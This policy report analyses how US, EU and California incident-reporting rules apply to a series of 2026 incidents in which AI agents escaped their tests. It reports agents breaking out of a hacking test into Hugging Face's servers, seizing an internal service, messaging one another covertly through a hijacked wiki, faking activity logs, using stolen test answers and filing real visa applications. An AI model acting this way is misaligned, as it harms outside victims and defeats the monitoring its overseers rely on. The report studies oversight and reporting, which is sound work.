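Uncertainty about the 2015 Act may have harmed information sharing more than any new reporting duty. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for security companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the Act first expired, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He also said CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding.

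The government is trying to expand voluntary reporting while it finishes the compulsory rule. On 7 December 2026 the White House told agencies to review their policies and encourage companies to share more cybersecurity information, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies have a year to do this and that the plan would ease companies' liability. A Korean article citing Bloomberg reports that the plan also covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose (Jeong, 2026).

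That last point matters for AI developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic had no clear duty to disclose their incidents in July. However, a presidential memorandum can only change how federal agencies treat a company that reports, so a victim or a shareholder could still sue. Only Congress could prevent that, and it has struggled even to keep the existing protection in force.

### An agent incident under the 2022 Act

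The 2022 Act has no provisions specific to AI agents, but it could cover some incidents involving them. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and leading AI developers are far too large to count as small businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore probably have to report under the 2024 proposal, though smaller companies, perhaps including Hugging Face, might not.

CISA's proposed definition of an incident would also help, because it covers serious damage "regardless of cause" and so would not require proof of a human attacker. If a developer's agent accidentally got into a large hospital's booking system and shut it down, the hospital would have to report it within 72 hours, as it would for a criminal attack.

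The developer might not have to report, because the duty belongs to the organisation that suffers the incident. If the rule had been in force in July 2026 and had covered Hugging Face, CISA would have received a report from a company that did not know whose agents had broken in. Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public within days anyway, so the duty would have added little.

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that the company's own agents had taken over an internal service, which made OpenAI a victim. If this counted as a substantial incident, the company would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

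OpenAI could have argued that the incident did not count because the service was internal and the disruption may not have been serious enough. The proposal also exempts security tests that an organisation requests on its own systems, and the agents were taking a hacking test that OpenAI had set. That exemption probably does not apply, because nobody had asked the agents to attack that service, but CISA has not addressed the question publicly.

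A report on 8 July would also have needed someone at CISA to see its importance. CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November. According to Mascellino, organisations use it to indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. They describe the activity using a standard list of attackers' methods. OpenAI could have recorded how its agents took control of the service, but the form has no obvious place to explain that the intrusion came from the company's own test, or that the company planned to restart the test.

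The 2015 Act would cover even less of what happened. Daniel thinks its definitions could be read to cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Act would probably protect OpenAI for sharing the software flaw its agents exploited and the accounts they used, but not for explaining why it let the test continue.

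## The European Union: from network security rules to the AI Act

The European Union passed a general law on reporting cyber incidents almost six years before Congress did, but its first attempt produced few reports.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Network and Information Security Directive (NIS) in 2013, arguing that a purely voluntary approach had left Europe poorly protected. No single disaster like the Colonial Pipeline attack forced the move to binding rules. The directive became law in 2016 and required operators of essential services, such as power grids and hospitals, to report incidents with a significant impact to a national authority.

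As a directive, NIS set goals that each member state then wrote into its own law. Each country decided which operators were essential and how serious an incident had to be before it had to be reported, so a hospital might have to report an outage in one country but not in another. The Commission set common thresholds for online services such as cloud providers, but they were high. One was an outage of more than five million user-hours, which a service with a million users would exceed only after five hours offline.

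### Reporting in stages

A second directive, NIS2, replaced the first in 2022. It covers many more industries and defines a significant incident for the whole EU as one that can cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. The Commission has since added lower thresholds for cloud providers and some other digital companies. For them, a loss of €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is less, is enough, and so is the theft of the company's trade secrets.

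A digital company must also report smaller incidents as a single incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent cause, and their combined cost reaches the financial threshold. A similar rule without the financial test would suit AI agents, since OpenAI's staff saw parts of the same problem three times in about six weeks.

NIS2 splits the report into stages:

| Deadline | What the company reports |
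|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the incident | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected |
| 72 hours after learning of the incident | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical signs of the intrusion |
| One month after the 72-hour report | A detailed account with the likely root cause and the remedies |

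Companies can report the root cause later, so they need not guess at it in the early reports. The authority must respond with initial feedback, and with advice if the company asks for it, within 24 hours of the early warning where possible. Every three months each country sends anonymised data to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Like aviation, NIS2 has a voluntary channel as well as a compulsory one, and companies may use it to report near misses.

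NIS2 covers more companies than the directive it replaced and has lower reporting thresholds, so a rise in reports would not prove that companies had become more willing to report. Many countries also started late. In November 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing the October deadline to write NIS2 into national law.

### The AI Act's two channels

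The AI Act of 2024 has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
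| Recipient | Usually the market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" |

Both duties concern a "serious incident". Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, sets out the definition. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

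- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers do not have to report near misses. If a recruitment agent rejected every applicant over 50, its provider would probably have to report a breach of discrimination law, but not if an employee caught the fault before any rejections went out.

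Under Article 73 the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can file an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The last rule would be useful for agents, because a hurried clean-up can destroy the memory or logs needed to work out what happened.

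The European Commission lists four aims for this duty: to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. Helping other companies learn from the incident is not on the list.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Accounts differ on whether Article 73 applies yet. Pustozerova and colleagues write that it has applied since 2 August 2026, but Hennis writes that the track for high-risk systems does not yet apply.

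The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, amended the Act to postpone Chapter III's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX and kept its original date, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which are defined in Chapter III. A provider could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Article 73 seems to be formally in force but with little or nothing to apply to until December 2027.

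Pustozerova and colleagues explain that a provider that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office rather than a national authority. If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent that ran on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, while a German company selling a similar agent based on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. Reports about the same fault in the model could therefore go to two different authorities.

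The amendment did not delay Article 55. Developers have had to comply with it since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office can demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model. The office can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

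### The code of practice

"Without undue delay" does not specify a number of days, but a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets exact limits. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 also binds developers that don't sign, and they must show compliance another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

In Commitment 9, signatories agree to send the AI Office a first report within these limits:

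| Event | Days after the developer learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should describe the chain of events, the root cause, the response and any related pattern, which may include near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn of near misses through the code only after a serious incident.

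The code also goes beyond the Act's definition by setting a separate deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which are not as such among the Act's four outcomes. This helps with agents, but a developer facing a fine could argue that a voluntary code cannot widen a legal duty.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it probably fell outside the Act altogether.

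Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The agents were taking an internal test, and OpenAI says that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the incident.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that this model is on sale in Europe and that OpenAI has reporting duties for it. OpenAI could reply that the test version had reduced safeguards and was not the product its customers use. But if removing safeguards took a model outside the Act, developers would face less oversight for the more dangerous versions of their models.

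The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not planned such a test, but its agents attacked a real company. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes, and that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act. The better reading is probably that the exemption no longer covers a test once it affects outsiders, who never agreed to take part.

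Even if the Act applied, the breach had to be serious enough to require a report. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Whether this was "serious harm to property" is debatable, since Hugging Face kept its code and recovered its servers. The breach fits the code of practice's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much more easily.

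Under the code, OpenAI's five days to report would have started on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the breach, and ended on 25 July. But if the agents' takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI owed the AI Office a report by 10 July, one day before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. That would have left the office little time to act, and OpenAI could have argued that the exemption for testing applied because the agents had not yet broken into another company's production systems.

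Hugging Face, as the victim, may have had its own reporting duties. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, explains that British and EU data protection law treats a breach of personal data the same way whether or not a human attacker caused it. The organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That report would go to a different office from OpenAI's report, so the two accounts of the incident could still be held separately.

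### OpenAI's notice and what followed

GovAI states that OpenAI told EU authorities about the incident, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the notice went to the AI Office. The reporting duty was presumably the one in Article 55, since Article 73 did not yet apply in July.

The date is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unattributed news report, says a Commission official stated on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. If so, OpenAI gave notice by 21 July, well within five days of linking its agents to the breach, but that notice may not have been a formal incident report.

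In July the AI Office could receive reports but could not yet fine anyone. It began using its new powers within about five weeks of getting them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes formal requests to some leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients.

Euronews reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, including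 whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

If Euronews is right, the binding powers went beyond voluntary cooperation, under which OpenAI chose what to publish and what its outside investigators could examine. The AI Office can ask its own questions, and a developer that gives it incomplete information risks a fine.

### The German website and RubyGems

The German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in May is a harder case for the regime. The agents used the site, a dormant wiki, to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000 posts over two months. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm.

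Hennis compares the incident with the Act's four outcomes and finds that only "serious harm to property" could arguably apply. A dormant wiki filled with unwanted posts falls well short of that. He acknowledges that this is his inference, not a regulator's ruling, but the definition is hard to read any other way.

It is not clear whether OpenAI reported the incident anyway. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report about the wiki but would not give its date. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Regnier said on 7 September only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which could have been the one about Hugging Face. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the German site. These accounts may all be based on the same remarks.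 A day after Regnier spoke, Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act had required OpenAI to file at all.

The Commission was clearer about another incident in May. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software package registry, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. The Act leaves room for this because it does not specify how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

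Neither incident seems to have done much damage, but both happened weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The agents' use of somebody else's website to pass messages was a useful warning, especially since hundreds of agents later cooperated in that attack. A reporting threshold based on harm excludes this kind of evidence until it is too late to prevent the harm. GovAI therefore recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

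A lower threshold would not help if the developer missed an incident or kept quiet about it. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. Outsiders made both incidents public. The code of practice asks signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and research. The AI Office could also take reports directly from the researchers and website owners who find traces of incidents.

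### What other developers learn

A report to the AI Office does not automatically reach anyone else who could use it. GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require developers to share their lessons routinely across the industry, nor does it require an independent investigation. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission could use this power after a serious incident, but it does not have to.

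The Commission already has outside experts it could consult. It says it held a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Most of the panel's members work in academia. All have signed declarations of confidentiality, so they can advise the AI Office but can't freely pass what they read to another developer.

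Article 78 provides the legal basis for this secrecy by requiring the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. The case for secrecy is that companies are more candid in private, as in nuclear power, and that publishing a full report could help attackers. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's position that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

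That is much weaker than the protection American pilots get. The AI Office receives the report, investigates the company and can fine it. The Act contains no promise like the FAA's not to use reports in enforcement. A developer therefore has reason to report little more than the Act requires, which would fit Euractiv's suspicion about OpenAI.

Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a full report, but not a short warning. The AI Office could tell all developers to check their test environments for open internet connections without naming the company that found one. There are so few developers that some might guess the company, but they would learn little that could hurt it. The Commission could also send warnings abroad. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) allows it to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

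In July 2026 developers learned from public statements, which the Act did not require. One of these statements prompted Anthropic to search its old tests, and no public evidence suggests that the AI Office had passed on a warning. OpenAI published its technical report in August even though it had already notified the EU, so the binding duty did not replace voluntary disclosure in this case.

A regulator that hears from several developers can notice what they have in common. If Anthropic did inform the Commission before 30 July, the AI Office could have asked which other developers used the same testing company, Irregular, and told them to check their past tests. This might have revealed Google's break-ins before September.

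## American rules for AI incidents: state laws that bind and federal guidance that does not

Three American states had passed laws on reporting AI incidents by the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but none of these laws clearly required anyone to report the break-in. In October 2026 federal agencies published voluntary guidance that plainly covers such a breach.

California passed the first of these state laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore makes AI developers disclose some of what they know while the state decides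 what else to require. To make that decision, the state needs to hear about events such as an agent breaking out of a test and into another company's systems.

### Four kinds of incident

The laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define the term identically, with four categories:

| Event | What else must be true |
|---|---|
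| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | It results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | It causes harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | It shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer was not testing for this behaviour |

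A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the incident must also involve particular kinds of conduct, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

These definitions leave out some alarming events. If thieves stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt, even though the main worry is what the thieves might do next. The first three categories would also not cover an agent that escaped and did $900 million of damage to a bank without injuring anyone.

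An analysis by the California State Assembly said the reporting system was meant to track "severe or high-risk events". The first three categories cover severe events, so an event that was only high-risk has to fit the fourth.

### What a developer has to file

California's SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report.

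California's form has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not have to include the agent's tool calls, the cause or the names of the victims. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, OpenAI could have met its duty with less information than it gave the public on 21 July.

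The 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company can avoid it by not looking for incidents. Anthropic did not discover its April break-in until July, and the 15 days would have started then.

The attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. A large developer can face up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a damaging disclosure. In the hypothetical example where a developer has a 25% chance of being found out, the fine would have to exceed $15 million before reporting cost less than staying silent.

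Members of the public can also file reports through the portal that developers use, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could have reported the breach itself. However, Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. This is a weakness because victims and outside researchers have uncovered many of the known incidents.

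The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law has no provision for warning other developers. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary each year.

### Testing the deception clause on the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide that clause into three elements, and an incident must meet all three.

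The model must first have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public knew that the agents had got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. That might count as deception, but the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

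Later evidence makes this element easier to meet. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like an attempt to subvert monitoring, though a lawyer could still dispute whether a model can intend to deceive.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is sensible, because developers sometimes try to make a model lie as a test, and the state doesn't need a report every time they succeed. OpenAI's test measured how well agents could hack assigned targets in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably meets this requirement.

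The last element, that the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest, and a company could honestly decide it either way. Arnold and Llerena point out that an agent that can hack on its own could do more harm, but the same is true of most improvements in AI. The breach cost little money and was far from causing 50 deaths. However, the law lists evading a developer's control as a route to catastrophe, and about 700 agents joined this attack without anyone telling them to.

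The clause also puts the steps in the wrong order. A report should start an investigation, and developers often can't tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it. SB 53 requires the developer to decide this before reporting, and if the developer decides it does not, the state may never learn about the incident.

### California's answer

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

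The spokesperson has a point, since an AI safety office would learn nothing about AI from a report that criminals had used a phishing email to steal an AI company's payroll data. But in the Hugging Face case, the company's own models carried out the attack against its wishes. A law could easily cover attacks by AI models without covering every attack on the companies that make them.

Snow's reading of the law is defensible, mainly because of the last element, but he gave it more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. The evidence of faked logs would have been a good reason to reexamine the deception clause, but the office did not indicate in its later statement that it had done so.

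Nobody outside the state government can tell whether any developer has filed a report. The state's register of agency reports, Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027 and none filed so far. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". CalMatters (2025) reported that critics had complained about limited public visibility before the law took effect. If the first summary contains no incidents after a year like 2026, that will be strong evidence that the reporting threshold is too high.

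### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In response to the breach, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, in which investigators can ask for much more than the four items on the form. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law.

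The request is useful because it would extend the law to models that the public can't use yet, but OpenAI's wording is narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face breach, in which agents downloaded private code. It probably would not cover the German website that OpenAI's agents filled with messages, since they stole nothing there. It also would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July, which was the best warning of what followed.

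Some people suspect that OpenAI would benefit from the burden regulation puts on its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. He said that staff, technology and internal reviews cost money that smaller developers may not have, and called the result a regulatory "moat". OpenAI says its new safeguards have come at "great cost", and in 2025 it told Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb the cost of compliance.

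Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary, and his objection applies much more to monitoring than to reporting. A developer can fill in a four-item form in an afternoon, while monitoring every training run takes engineers and computing power. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If the legislature applied the same threshold to any new monitoring duty, most small developers would avoid the cost, though a competitor just above the threshold would not.

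### What California and New York have changed so far

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the definition of a critical safety incident does not seem to have changed. Newsom did sign two related laws in September. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organisations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither will help soon, because the state has until May 2027 to set the certification criteria and until December 2027 to prepare the register.

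On 18 September Newsom told state officials to recommend further changes. One item in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) was a wider definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revives parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

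That bill was SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Nobody can test that claim now, but auditors might at least have asked why OpenAI was not running its monitors on a hacking test.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. When its new session opened in December, members introduced several AI bills, including some on independent oversight of frontier developers.

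A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced the bill yet. If Congress passed it without adding a federal reporting duty, developers could have fewer obligations than they had before the breach.

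New York is putting the RAISE Act into practice through a new state office, DIGIT, which monitors incidents and enforces the law. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a law based on the cost and computing power of training a model can't account for AI agents, because the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used freely available models, running on local machines, to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

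Freely available models create a further gap because their developers can't see what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone involved in supplying and using an agent. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

Critics are right about what the threshold misses, but it is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing power it used. A rule based on autonomy and tools might cover thousands of small businesses with office agents, which would lead to the same dispute over scope that has delayed the federal cyber reporting rule. New York could keep mandatory reporting for frontier developers and open a simple voluntary channel for everyone else.

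### The federal definition of a control incident

The federal guidance covers much more of what happened in 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's current name for advanced AI.) Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, highlights the guidance's emphasis on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, a description that fits the models in OpenAI's test well.

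Under the guidance, a control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

The agencies distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its data. One event can be both, but a control incident might instead involve moving a machine, sending an unauthorised message or spending money.

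In October, Anthropic disclosed an incident that a conventional security team might not have considered reportable, although the model had clearly departed from its assigned task. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

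The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs. If an attacker hides text in a document instructing an office agent to email a secret file, the agencies do not treat this as a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but a company may not be able to make it on the first day. The building firm with the poisoned ordering guide would at first have seen an agent sending a file to a stranger for no obvious reason. Companies should therefore be able to report an incident before they classify its cause.

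A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, a developer might find an open internet connection in a test environment before any agent has used it. The guidance covers this discovery, which other developers could act on the same day, but SB 53 does not.

The state and federal definitions give roughly these results when applied to the 2026 incidents and to the building firm. Only the result for the Hugging Face breach comes from California itself.

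| Incident | Critical safety incident under state law? | Control incident under federal guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal service | Only if the deception clause applies | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | California says no | Yes |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Probably not | Yes |
| Claude model files real visa applications | No | Probably |
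| Claude model sends a false tip to the police | No | Probably |
| Hidden text makes the building firm's agent leak a file | No | No, because an attacker instructed it |

"Significant" is the vaguest word in the federal definition. Under the guidance, companies should set up their own severity scores, and the agencies list a common scoring system as future work. Until a common system exists, two developers could treat the same event differently.

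### Ten voluntary practices

The guidance contains ten practices in five stages. Much of it reads like a list of what went wrong at OpenAI over the summer.

| Stage | Practices | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Agents found ways onto the internet and left messages for one another |
| Detect | Monitoring; checks on the monitors | OpenAI had monitors for misconduct but had not run them on the test |
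| Respond | Evidence; shutting down the activity | On-call staff let the test continue after an alert |
| Recover | Stronger containment before agents resume | Hacking tests resumed two days after responders found a serious incident |
| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | OpenAI told all three, but only after the breach was over |

The advice on preparation is that developers should give agents access only to what they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible and limit communication between agents. Developers should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. That assumption would have changed the response at several companies, where staff relied on an environment being closed when it wasn't.

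*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers depend almost entirely on AI monitors because they have too much data for people to read. In the guidance, the agencies also call for senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. At OpenAI, on-call staff made at least one of those decisions.

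Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer writes that the guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The guidance also calls for developers to keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. These steps would produce much better evidence than California's short statement.

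Keeping the three audiences separate makes sense. A victim needs to know which accounts and servers an agent used. A government agency needs enough detail to see whether other companies have the same problem, and the public can wait for a fuller report. Public disclosure may be the most useful kind for other developers, since OpenAI's public statement led Anthropic to go back to its old tests.

But a company can adopt the first seven practices and skip the last three without breaking any law. Because the first seven protect the company itself, it has good reason to adopt them anyway. Reporting mostly protects others, so it is the part of the guidance that most needs to be required by law.

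SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet that standard would violate state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding in California. However, a developer would have little reason to choose a standard that covered far more incidents, and Cal OES would first have to decide that the guidance was strict enough about deadlines and the contents of reports, so it would be simpler to change the definition in SB 53.

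### The White House process

After Anthropic's October disclosure, the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force chose Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

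There is no public sign yet of a finished process, and no general federal law makes the "must" binding. Large AI developers may still try to comply, because they have many reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. But they can't easily do so when nobody has said which incidents count, what a report should contain or what will happen to it afterwards.

"Immediately" is also unclear. If it means on the day of discovery, the Philadelphia police would have heard about Claude's false tip only days sooner. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period.

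Who receives the reports also matters. NIST, a little like NASA in aviation, does not regulate the companies that would report to it, so developers may be fairly open with it. Michael works for the Department of War, which buys AI systems, and a developer might hesitate to describe an embarrassing failure to an important customer.

Hoefer warns more broadly that a candid report could help a regulator, a prosecutor or somebody suing the company. The federal channels are new, so developers do not yet know how officials will use what they send.

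More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. NIST announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

NIST plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. It also lists evidence collection, information sharing and how responsibility is divided between developers, deployers and users as areas for further work. These are among the main things a shared learning mechanism would need, so the government has recognised what is missing but has not yet provided it.

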